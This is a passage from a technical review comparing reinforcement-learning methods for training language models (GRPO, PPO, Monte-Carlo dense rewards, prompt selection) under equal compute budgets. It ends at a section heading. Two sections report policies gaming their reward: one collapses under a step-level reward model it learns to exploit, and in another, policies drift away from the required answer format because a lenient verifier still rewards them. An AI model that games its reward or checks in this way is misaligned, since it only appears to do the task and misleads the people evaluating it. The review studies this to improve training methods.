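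Measuring compute in tokens gives a different result from measuring it in hours because a continuation takes less GPU time than a rollout of the same length. The software generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them, while GRPO spends 61% of its time on updates. Based on the team's timings on an H200 GPU, generating and training on a million tokens of rollouts takes about 126 seconds, while generating a million tokens of continuations takes about 32. Counting tokens therefore overstates the GPU time used by the Monte-Carlo reward's continuations, relative to rollouts, by a factor of roughly four.

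GPU-hours are closest to what a developer pays, but they depend on the hardware and on how well each team has optimised its software. Token counts are easier to reproduce. An equal-update comparison shows whether the extra scores contain useful information, but it doesn't settle which method to use, because generating the continuations takes compute.

Even the lead at equal updates depends on the training recipe. Singh and colleagues ran a separate experiment with a learning rate ten times higher and 32 updates. When they gave the step scores a low weight, they found no difference from GRPO larger than 3 points over 14 seeds. When they gave the step scores a high weight, training with them scored 12.4 points below GRPO.

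### Fewer continuations, or none

An obvious way to save tokens is to sample fewer continuations. This makes the value estimates cruder, but the effect on training is small, because at four continuations per cut the sampling noise accounts for only 4% of the average squared size of an update. The rest comes from other sources, such as which prompts and rollouts happen to be in the batch. The team compared three versions of the reward on twelve new seeds:

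| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Updates within the budget | Difference from GRPO, equal tokens | Difference from GRPO, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

A learned critic avoids continuations. This study used a linear model that predicted success from the policy's internal activations, which is much simpler than the full network that PPO trains. One version credited each segment with the change in predicted success and finished 0.4 points behind GRPO at equal tokens. Another subtracted the prediction from the final reward, as a reference value, and finished 0.7 points ahead. But fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time the two versions finished 1.2 and 0.7 points behind GRPO, respectively.

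The team also ran a three-seed pilot with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model trained to judge individual steps. Accuracy collapsed to about 4%, with or without the verifier's reward added, and in the run without it the policy stopped putting its answers in the answer box. A likely cause, described in the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, is that the usual method adds up the scores of all later steps, so errors accumulate and the policy can gain reward from steps that the reward model overrates. Monte-Carlo scores are safer in this respect because they come from verified answers.

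Stopping at the token budget gives the Monte-Carlo reward less training time than GRPO. In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues therefore trained every method for longer than GRPO took to use up its token budget, about 1.3 hours on an A100 GPU, and raised the response limit from 380 tokens to 768. Two of the four methods make more use of each sample. One, modelled on the earlier Monte-Carlo method VinePPO, takes four optimiser steps on each batch. The other trains on the continuations instead of discarding them.

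| Method | Difference from GRPO, equal tokens | Difference from GRPO, equal time | 95% interval at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte-Carlo, 4 continuations | −6.6 | −3.3 | −4.3 to −2.4 |
| Monte-Carlo, 1 continuation | −4.2 | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 |
| VinePPO-style, 4 steps per batch | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| Training on continuations | −4.6 | −5.2 | −6.3 to −4.1 |

None of them beat GRPO, but the gaps are much smaller at 768 tokens than at 380. The 380-token limit cut off 73% of the starting model's responses, compared with 20% at 768 tokens. Every run at 380 tokens was therefore partly learning to finish within the limit, and a method with 50 updates had little chance to learn this. The 14.3-point deficit is a poor estimate of how much the reward would lower performance in other settings.

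The ranking also depends on when the runs are stopped. The VinePPO-style method used up its token budget after 0.52 hours, when it was level with GRPO. By 1.3 hours it was behind, because it had improved quickly and then levelled off. A single comparison at equal time can favour a method that improves early, so it is better to plot accuracy against time for the whole run.

### Screening a reward without training on it

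Full training runs take a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes test a reward on a few fixed batches first. They compute the update the reward would produce and compare it with a separate estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. Singh and colleagues used a version of this test that also allows for noise in the update. In this test, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as plain GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token.

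The per-token ratings ranked the three Monte-Carlo versions correctly. To predict scores from the ratings, the team assumed that a reward with an efficiency of 0.145 would reach, after 1,000 tokens, the accuracy that GRPO reaches after 145. Averaged over training, the predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five rewards they checked. The predicted average leads for the two critics were 2.0 and 0.9 points, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. The test is good enough to reject a compute-heavy reward, but it can't confirm a gain of a point or two.

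### How to establish a difference of one point

A 14-point deficit is clear without elaborate statistics. The differences between the critics and GRPO are much smaller, about as large as the chance variation between training runs, and the study's methods are designed for differences of that size.

The researchers paired the runs by seed. Two methods with the same seed drew their training prompts from the same sequence and used the same random numbers in evaluation, so subtracting one score from the other removes some of the random variation they share. In one of the study's comparisons, these paired differences still had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A 95% interval around the average difference would be ±1.7 points with five seeds and about ±0.35 with 60, so a gain of 0.8 points would be distinguishable from zero only with the larger number of seeds.

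They also preregistered each study, writing down its hypotheses, main comparisons and margins before running it. This prevents a team from running ten comparisons and presenting the best one as the planned one. The plans were internal files, not entries in a public registry, so their dates are weaker evidence than public timestamps. Some results were not preregistered, including the 1.5-point lead at equal updates and the 7.8-point deficit at equal time.

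Running several tests raises the risk of a false alarm. If four methods are all identical to GRPO and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test comes out significant at the 5% level is about 19%. The study uses Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of four p-values to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3 and so on. After the first failure, all remaining results count as not significant. The correction covers the tests within each study but not across all 35 studies in the series, so an isolated result with a p-value of 0.03 deserves some suspicion.

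A result that is not significant doesn't show that two methods are equal, since a small experiment can miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin, usually 2 points here, and test whether they can rule out a difference at least that large in either direction. In the equal-time experiment, the VinePPO-style method was significantly worse than GRPO, but the researchers could rule out a deficit of 2 points or more. The reward with one continuation per cut had the same average deficit of 1.1 points, but its scores varied more between seeds, so they could show neither that it was worse than GRPO nor that it was within 2 points of it.

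### Choosing prompts of middling difficulty

One method in the study did beat GRPO at equal compute. It changes which prompts the policy trains on and keeps the reward the same. Groups in which every response gets the same reward provide no learning signal for GRPO, so prompts that the policy solves about half the time should be the most useful.

Before each update, the method draws 24 candidate prompts and uses a linear critic to predict how often the policy will solve each one. It trains on the six whose predicted solve rates are closest to one half, plus two others chosen at random. Each prediction takes one pass through the model and generates no tokens.

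| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over GRPO, equal tokens | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain over GRPO, equal time | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Number of seeds | 54 | 60 |
| Gain on 1,543 new MATH problems, equal tokens, 24 seeds | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

The new problems were needed because results depend on the choice of test problems as well as the seeds. When the researchers accounted for both on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the interval for the gain included zero with the original 200 problems but not with the larger set.

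The other four models showed no significant gain on the same training problems. For Qwen3-1.7B, six seeds had given a significant gain of 1.0 points, and most papers on training methods would have stopped there. But 18 new seeds gave a difference of almost exactly zero.

A control run shows that the choice of prompts matters. Drawing 24 candidate prompts for every eight used also takes the policy through the dataset three times as fast, which might itself help. The control run therefore used eight picked at random from each 24. It did no better than plain GRPO and trailed the selection method by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and about 1 point on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

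Selection helped when the policy was likely to fail on most candidate prompts, so that choosing prompts with a predicted success rate near 50% moved training towards easier ones. The gain is usually attributed to having more groups with both correct and incorrect answers, but selection increased the share of such groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting, while accuracy rose in only some. To test the role of difficulty, the team kept the model and the problems fixed and aimed for prompts with a predicted success rate of 25%. The gain disappeared on both models. Five of the six preregistered tests of the difficulty explanation succeeded. In the sixth, Llama-3.2-1B was expected to gain but showed no significant improvement.

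DAPO's filter, which generates groups of responses and then discards those where every response earned the same reward, scored 1.8 points below plain GRPO at equal tokens. The discarded groups had used up part of the token budget. A comparison at equal updates would not have counted those tokens, and so would have overstated the filter's performance.

### GRPO with a higher learning rate

Most of the gain from prompt selection is temporary. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lead peaked at 2.6 points after about a fifth of the token budget and then shrank to 0.8. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the budget reduced the lead from 1.9 points to 0.5. If a method mainly speeds up early training, a higher learning rate might do the same for the baseline.

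On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling GRPO's learning rate raised its score by 1.9 points, matching prompt selection at the original rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same change lowered GRPO's score by about 3 points. When the team started at the doubled rate and lowered it steadily to zero, GRPO finished only half a point behind prompt selection, which would have seemed clearly better if the search had stopped earlier. When prompt selection used the same falling rate, its advantage over GRPO was 0.2 points, and the test showed that any remaining difference was smaller than 1 point.

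None of these schedules was tuned for prompt selection, so a better one might restore some of its lead. But prompt selection needs a critic and extra computation, and a developer can come within half a point of it by changing only the learning rate. This is a smaller version of the problem with the untuned PPO baseline. The default learning rate was sensibly chosen for stability on separate problems before the main studies, yet a higher rate added 1.9 points to the baseline on Qwen3-0.6B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the falling rate added only 0.4 points, which could be chance.

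### What a lenient verifier teaches

In most of these runs, the verifier checked the answer in the box that the prompt asked for, or the last number in the response if there was no box. Some policies gradually stopped using the box because they could earn the reward without it. A response cut off at the token limit could also earn the reward if its last number happened to be right.

Singh and colleagues detected this drift by rescoring responses with a strict verifier that accepted only boxed answers. In an extreme case, a Qwen3-4B run scored 81.4% under the lenient verifier and 0.4% under the strict one. Drift affected up to 49 of the 408 evaluations in a study and was most common in long runs and at high learning rates.

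It can also distort a comparison, since one method may drift more than the other. With twice the usual budget on Qwen3-0.6B, prompt selection led GRPO by 2.1 points over 12 seeds when both trained on the lenient verifier. GRPO's runs had drifted more often. The lead fell to 0.1 points when both trained on the strict verifier with the same seeds. Training on the strict verifier did not lower accuracy even under the lenient scoring, and in this experiment it raised GRPO's score by 2.3 points.

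Accepting any clearly stated answer is still better for evaluation, as Lyu's results showed. In the training reward, a strict rule keeps the policy from drifting into formats that the software parses less reliably.

### How far the result reaches

The budget rule favoured methods that use few tokens per update. Singh and colleagues set each token budget to cover about 48 updates with the reward that used the most tokens per update, so the main comparison measured that reward early in its training. They fixed the rule in advance, to give that reward at least some training within a manageable budget. The results therefore show which method is ahead after a short run, but give little evidence about final performance. In the experiment with longer responses, the reward with one continuation per cut needed 25% more time than GRPO to reach the same accuracy. The other three never reached it, although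 their runs lasted between 1.27 and 2.5 times as long as GRPO's.

The optimiser settings may also have suited GRPO better. Every method took one small step per batch, and the team did not tune the learning rate separately for each reward. A method that gets only 50 batches might need to learn more from each. In a three-seed pilot, taking four steps per batch raised the Monte-Carlo reward's score by 7.7 points at equal tokens and lowered GRPO's by 5.9. At equal time, the four-step Monte-Carlo version was 1.9 points behind one-step GRPO, with an interval from −7.9 to +4.2. Much of the original deficit at equal time may therefore come from the optimiser settings rather than the reward.

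The study covers mathematics problems with numerical answers, models of up to four billion parameters and responses of at most 768 tokens. Reasoning models now write much longer responses, and the effect on the ranking is hard to predict because longer solutions give step scores more opportunity to help but also make continuations require more compute. In a sweep of 43 dense-reward runs on Qwen2.5-7B, no configuration had a higher average gain than plain GRPO, even at equal updates, so the negative result is not limited to the smallest models.

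### Which budgets the positive results used

Several papers report that dense rewards work, and their compute budgets explain part of the disagreement. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced PPO's critic with value estimates from nine continuations sampled at every reasoning step, and used the changes in value between steps as advantages. It scored higher than PPO, GRPO and iterated rejection sampling on MATH and GSM8K. All the methods used 64 training rollouts per problem, but VinePPO sampled its continuations in addition to those rollouts.

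Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long on a 7-billion-parameter model, but VinePPO needed far fewer updates. It reached PPO's best accuracy three times as fast on the smaller model and about 1.5 times as fast on the larger one. This is good evidence that sampling can beat a learned critic at equal compute, particularly as the team had tuned the settings for PPO. It doesn't show that VinePPO would beat GRPO at equal time, since GRPO has no critic to train.

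Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that more continuations made training faster overall, whereas in the newer study one continuation was better than four. The way the methods use the scores may explain this. VinePPO's advantages consist entirely of value differences, so noisy estimates directly damage the update. The newer reward adds those differences to GRPO's ordinary advantage, which remains informative even when the differences are noisy. The VinePPO experiments also started from models already fine-tuned on the task and made eight passes over the same problems. When good problems are scarcer than GPU time, it is reasonable to hold the number of rollouts per problem equal.

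Scoring every step takes more compute as responses get longer. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the compute needed to sample continuations along a long solution as prohibitive, and uses a tree of samples instead. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, September 2026) scores only one part of a response. It trains agents that do simulated household tasks, shop online and search for answers. Its method, PROVER, has a language model compare successful and failed attempts and pick out up to four consecutive actions that may have decided the outcome. The policy then finishes the task eight times from just before those actions and eight times from just after. If the success rate is higher from just after, those actions get the increase as extra credit.

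The averages over the three tasks, after 100 updates, were:

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as PROVER | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| SPO-chain, which scores many segments | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

PROVER generated only 2% to 17% more tokens than GRPO, so its continuations were a small part of the total. SPO-chain generated 78% more tokens than GRPO on the household tasks and was no better on average with the smaller model. When Jung and colleagues replaced the segment chosen by the language model with a random one, PROVER's average for the 4B model fell to 59.7, about the same as GRPO's. The benefit of the samples seems to depend on choosing the right place to take them.

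The comparison still favours PROVER in some ways. Its control run added rollouts to each GRPO update, but the mathematics results from Singh and colleagues suggest that GRPO gains more from extra updates than from extra rollouts. On the search task, a PROVER update took 62% longer than a GRPO update, so GRPO could have made about 160 updates in the time PROVER took to make 100. The reported uncertainty comes from three evaluations of each trained model and leaves out variation between training runs. On the household tasks, however, PROVER took only 10% longer per update and scored 4.5 points higher with the 4B model, a gap that ten more GRPO updates would be unlikely to close.

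Some dense-reward methods also change which prompts they train on. PRIME learns its step scores from correct and incorrect final answers, without labels for individual steps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PRIME also keeps only prompts whose rollouts include both successes and failures. Comparing it with GRPO on unfiltered prompts would mix the effects of the reward and the filter. GRPO should get the same filter, and the token count should include the groups the filter discards.

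## PPO against GRPO: the answer changes with batch size

Most tests of dense rewards used GRPO as the main baseline, but a method that beats GRPO may still lose to PPO. Published comparisons differ on which of the two is stronger. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trains models to call software tools in several languages. With the same reward and training budget, GRPO produced the right function call 66.9% of the time and PPO 58.4%. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) trains a policy to choose settings for AI agents, and PPO reached 85.7% on GSM8K while GRPO reached 81.2%. Both papers attribute their result to GRPO's comparison of rewards within a group. This makes learning from sparse rewards more stable according to the first paper, but weakens the signal from them according to the second.

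Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that neither PPO nor GRPO is better in general. The better choice depends on the batch size (the number of rollouts per update), how heavily PPO relies on its critic, and the task. Their evidence comes from more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

### How PPO relies on its critic

An estimate of the policy gradient can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance measures how much the estimate varies from batch to batch, which happens because each batch contains only a few of the possible responses. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the estimates from infinitely many batches. A larger batch reduces the variance but not the bias.

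PPO trades one against the other through generalised advantage estimation, introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction before token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, and let $V_{T+1}$ stand for the reward the response actually earns. If the only reward comes at the end and PPO doesn't discount it, the advantage of token $t$ is

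$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\lambda^k\,(V_{t+k+1}-V_{t+k})$$

Suppose a response has three tokens and earns a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.7 after it and 0.6 after the second. The steps from each prediction to the next, and from the last prediction to the reward, are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. With $\lambda=0$, the first token gets an advantage of 0.3, which depends entirely on the critic. With $\lambda=1$, it gets 0.6, the actual reward minus the critic's first prediction. With $\lambda=0.5$, it gets 0.35.

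At $\lambda=1$ the critic supplies only a reference value, so even a bad critic adds no bias, but each token's advantage includes all the randomness in the rest of the response. A lower $\lambda$ replaces some of that randomness with the critic's predictions (bootstrapping), which usually lowers the variance but adds bias if the predictions are wrong. In simulated control tasks, *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that training was faster at first with low values of $\lambda$ but reached better final scores with high values.

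A fixed $\lambda$ makes PPO rely more on the critic as responses get longer. With $\lambda=0.95$ and 1,000 tokens, the actual reward has a weight of about $6\times10^{-23}$ in the first token's advantage. Wei and colleagues therefore used $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the length of the response. For long responses, this keeps the reward's weight at the first token near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ regardless of length. They tested $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, which give weights of about 0.005%, 14% and 51%. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore means heavier reliance on the critic. GRPO has no critic and so avoids the bias a critic can introduce, but it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

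### Why the better gradient depends on the batch

Common optimisers such as Adam largely ignore the size of a gradient, so what matters most is its direction. Wei and colleagues measure this by the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a batch of size $B$, they approximate the expected cosine as

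$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The alignment $c$ is the cosine between the true gradient and the gradient that an infinitely large batch would give. It falls below 1 when bias turns the average gradient away from the true one. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single rollout's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

The table uses invented values for $c$ and $\nu$. PPO with heavy bootstrapping has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, PPO with light bootstrapping has $c=0.95$ and $\nu=200$, and GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=400$.

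| Batch size | PPO, heavy | PPO, light | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The curves for GRPO and heavily bootstrapped PPO cross where

$$B^*=\frac{c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{GRPO}}-c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{PPO}}}{c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2-c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2}=\frac{0.64\times400-100}{1-0.64}\approx433$$

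Against the lightly bootstrapped version, GRPO needs a batch of about 1,650. If a longer task made every noise scale four times as large, both crossover batch sizes would also be four times as large. Wei and colleagues prove that, when a single bounded reward comes at the end, an upper limit on the noise of a basic policy-gradient estimator grows in proportion to the number of actions, though the actual noise may grow more slowly.

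### One objective, two ways to compute advantages

Comparisons of PPO and GRPO often vary more than the critic. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) used the same model and training dataset for both methods, but its PPO and GRPO runs applied the KL penalty in different places and averaged the loss over tokens differently.

Wei and colleagues gave both methods the same objective, which replaces PPO's usual clip with a rule that drops any token whose probability is less than half, or more than five times, what it was when the rollout was generated. Only the advantages differ, so the study isolates the effect of the critic well, but its "PPO" and "GRPO" are not quite the algorithms most papers use as baselines.

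The team ran three kinds of task:

- Control: a small network swings up a pole (Pendulum) or moves a simulated runner (HalfCheetah) for 5, 25 or 200 actions. Batch sizes ranged from 4 to 65,536, with five seeds.
- Mathematics: Qwen2.5-3B learned from 10,000 problems, with batches of 4 to 4,096 and three seeds.
- Terminal: Qwen3.5-4B completed computing tasks by running commands for up to 64 turns, with batches of 128 to 2,048 and one seed.

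These are the average test scores for the language models, over five mathematics benchmarks or two terminal benchmarks:

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
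| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Every version of PPO has a higher average than GRPO at small batch sizes. At large batch sizes, GRPO beats the version that relies most on its critic and matches the others. Larger batches also help PPO, as Xu and colleagues found on code, but they help GRPO more.

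The control tasks show the effect of length more clearly because the rest of the task stays the same. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO leads:

| Task and number of actions | Against α = 0.1 | Against α = 0.5 | Against α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | 65,536 | tie at 65,536 | tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
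| HalfCheetah, 25 | 4,096 | tie at 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

Direct measurements of the gradients in these tasks support the explanation. GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah as the number of actions increased from 5 to 200. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint after the start of training, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. The cosine formula predicted the measured values with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. The team did not compare PPO and GRPO gradients across batch sizes in the language models, so the evidence for the explanation there is the pattern of scores.

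In this study, a "tie" means a gap of no more than twice its standard error, which is a weaker standard than the equivalence tests that Singh and colleagues used for dense rewards. The result also depends on which problems are used for the comparison. On the validation math problems, PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ scored 57.5 at the largest batch and GRPO scored 56.8, each with a standard error of 0.2. PPO would still be ahead by the same rule, although the team also used these problems to choose checkpoints.

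### The bill for the critic

PPO trains a critic as well as the policy, so it uses more compute than GRPO at the same batch size. On the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and a batch of 128 scored 33.8 using an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO scored 32.9 with a batch of 512 and 342 GPU-hours. At a batch of 2,048, all three methods tied, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute than the two versions of PPO.

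These estimates leave out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours on the terminal tasks. Adding all of it to the small-batch run raises PPO's total from 91 to 141 GPU-hours, or from 27% to 41% of GRPO's, which is still clearly lower. A team can spread those 50 hours over several runs if it reuses the critic, but not if it trains only one model. At the largest batch, counting the pretraining would increase GRPO's advantage.

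Pretraining takes a larger share of the data in the small mathematics runs. It used 3,200 rollouts, as many as a run of 800 updates with a batch of 4. PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ scored 43.0 in that run, close to the 43.3 that GRPO reached with a batch of 16. PPO therefore needs half as many rollouts as GRPO if pretraining is included, or a quarter if it is left out. The GPU time is small, at about 0.5 hours.

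Leaving critic warm-up out of PPO's sample count isn't unusual. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes 30 batches of it from the counts in its PPO curves. That is reasonable when comparing PPO runs with each other, but it would overstate PPO's sample efficiency in a comparison with GRPO.

A more serious gap is that every terminal run stopped after 200 updates. If compute grows in proportion to batch size, GRPO with a batch of 128 would take about 85 GPU-hours for 200 updates, so it could run about 330 updates in 141 hours, but nobody ran that comparison. The result shows that PPO with small batches beats GRPO on compute when GRPO's batches are four times as large, but GRPO might do better with small batches and more updates.

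### Was the comparison fair?

The critic received the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks, none of which the policy had. This made little difference to the mathematics scores. By the last token, the informed critic explained 97% of the variation in rewards and an ordinary one 53%, but the resulting policies were within 0.3 points of each other on the benchmark average. The team ran this check only on mathematics and only with $\alpha=1.5$, where PPO relies least on the critic. Anyone learning a reward for open-ended conversation would usually have no reference answer to show the critic.

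Each terminal run used one seed, so the reported errors reflect only variation across repeated evaluations of the same model. PPO leads in all four comparisons at the two smaller batch sizes, by 2.9 to 5.9 points, which makes the direction believable. The size of the lead and the batch size at which it disappears are much less certain.

PPO also drew one rollout per problem, while GRPO drew groups of 2 at a batch of 4 in mathematics, rising to 16 at batches of 256 and above. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, half the groups of 2 have equal rewards and give GRPO no learning signal. A batch of 4 can't hold a large group, so this is partly a weakness of GRPO itself. Small groups don't explain the results at large batches, because groups of 16 gave GRPO gradients close to the best the team measured at a batch of 4,096. Li and colleagues also found similar learning curves for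 groups of 8 and 16 when the total number of responses was equal.

The learning rate is a bigger concern, because Wei and colleagues used the same rate for the policy, $10^{-6}$, at every batch size in the language-model runs, though they tried several settings for the critic. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO and found that the rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch without changing the rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy. They used $10^{-6}$ for a batch of 1,024 responses, so their rule would give a sixteenth of that for a batch of 4. However, they tested no batches smaller than 512 responses with GRPO or 256 with PPO. Too high a rate probably does more harm when gradients are noisy, so the fixed rate may have contributed to GRPO's deficit at small batches.

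Li and colleagues also object to comparing batch sizes after equal numbers of updates. In the mathematics runs, the largest batch used 1,024 times as many rollouts as the smallest. PPO and GRPO had equal numbers of policy-training rollouts at each batch size, so comparing the two methods at the same batch size is fair in that respect. But the trend across batch sizes mixes the effect of a larger batch with the effect of more data.

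### The same process reward with PPO and with GRPO

All of these rewards came from a program or a simulator. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried both optimisers with a learned reward in *AgentArk*. They trained a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, on debates between copies of a larger model. They froze it and used it to train a smaller model with PPO or GRPO. Across four training datasets and two tests, PPO scored higher in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 points. A single score near 53% on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

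This is the right design for testing whether a reward depends on its optimiser, but the paper reports it unreliably. One appendix describes PPO as slightly more accurate, and another describes GRPO as more accurate. The formula for PPO's advantage has no critic and normalises the scores for each prompt, as GRPO's does. PPO's four GSM8K scores are also identical to four that the paper reports elsewhere for its main method, which uses GRPO. The rows may be mislabelled, so the experiment can't show which optimiser suits the reward better.

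### What one batch size can settle

A comparison at one batch size can show which method to use for that size, task and model. That is enough for a developer whose hardware or budget already fixes the batch size, but it can't show that one algorithm is better in general. Wei and colleagues note that VAPO and SAO, two recent critic-based methods with strong results against GRPO, used batches of 512 and 128 respectively. Both are below the 1,024 at which GRPO caught up with PPO at $\alpha=0.5$ in the mathematics runs, so their leads might shrink with larger batches. The crossover could also move with model size, which the study did not vary within either language task.

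Anyone testing a new method risks choosing the weaker baseline. A method that scored 36 on the terminal tasks with a batch of 512 would beat GRPO by 3.1 points but lose to both versions of PPO. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO would be a sufficient baseline, since PPO scored about the same and needed more compute.

A new reward can also have a large effect at one batch size and almost none at another. If a denser reward halved GRPO's noise scale in the worked example from 400 to 200 and left its alignment at 1, the expected cosine would rise from 0.37 to 0.49 at a batch of 64, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 at 4,096. A team that tested only the small batch could conclude that the reward leads to a better policy when it only reduces the number of rollouts needed. Repeating the comparison at a much larger batch, with the learning rate retuned for both methods, would help distinguish the two effects.

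## Model size and training length: rankings that change with scale

Rankings can change with model size and training length as well as with batch size. Wei and colleagues trained one model per language task, and the comparisons of step-by-step rewards at equal budgets came mostly from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model. But developers usually want to know how a method will perform on a larger model that trains for longer. An advantage in a small experiment may grow with scale, as PPO's gain on code did between 7 and 34 billion parameters in Xu and colleagues' work, but it may also vanish or reverse.

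### Eight algorithms at four sizes

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) put 51 training algorithms into one codebase and compared eight of them on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the training problems came from GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of solutions the models had generated. GRPO ran only at the two smaller sizes because each run needed two GPUs.

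Three of the preference methods are relatives of DPO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. KTO learns from single responses with a good or bad label, so it needs no pairs. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test problems, in percent. The last column rescores the 7B models with a more flexible answer extractor:

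| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

SimPO scored lowest of these methods at each of the three smaller sizes and highest at 7B. SFT fell from the best of the methods without rollouts at 1.5B to the worst at 7B. GRPO led SFT by 3.6 points at 1.5B but used about 12 times as many GPU-hours, and the study doesn't show whether that lead would hold on a larger model.

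### How much of the reversal is real

Much of SimPO's rise comes from the answer format, because the main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. With the flexible extractor, DPO comes first at 7B and SimPO drops to fourth. The flexible score can also be wrong, since this kind of extractor usually takes the last number in a response, which may come after the real answer.

The 3B results depend even more on the scoring rule. The untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. SFT seems to add almost 8 points under strict scoring, but in the original run it lowered the flexible score by almost 19 points.

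The ranking of SFT and DPO reverses with model size under both scoring rules. SFT led by 5.3 points at 1.5B, and DPO led at 7B by 7.4 points with strict scoring and 4.7 with flexible scoring. However, the 7B figures effectively come from one training run per method. After the main experiments, Li discovered that the code never passed the random seed to the part of PyTorch that orders the training data, so runs with different seeds were usually identical. Li fixed this and repeated the runs at 1.5B with three seeds and at 3B with one or two, but not at 7B.

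The repeats show that a single run can be misleading. SimPO's score at 1.5B fell from 43.4% in the original run to an average of 38.7%, and two DPO runs at 3B differed by 4 points. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B is only 2 points, smaller than the gap between those two DPO runs.

### Equal settings are not equal tuning

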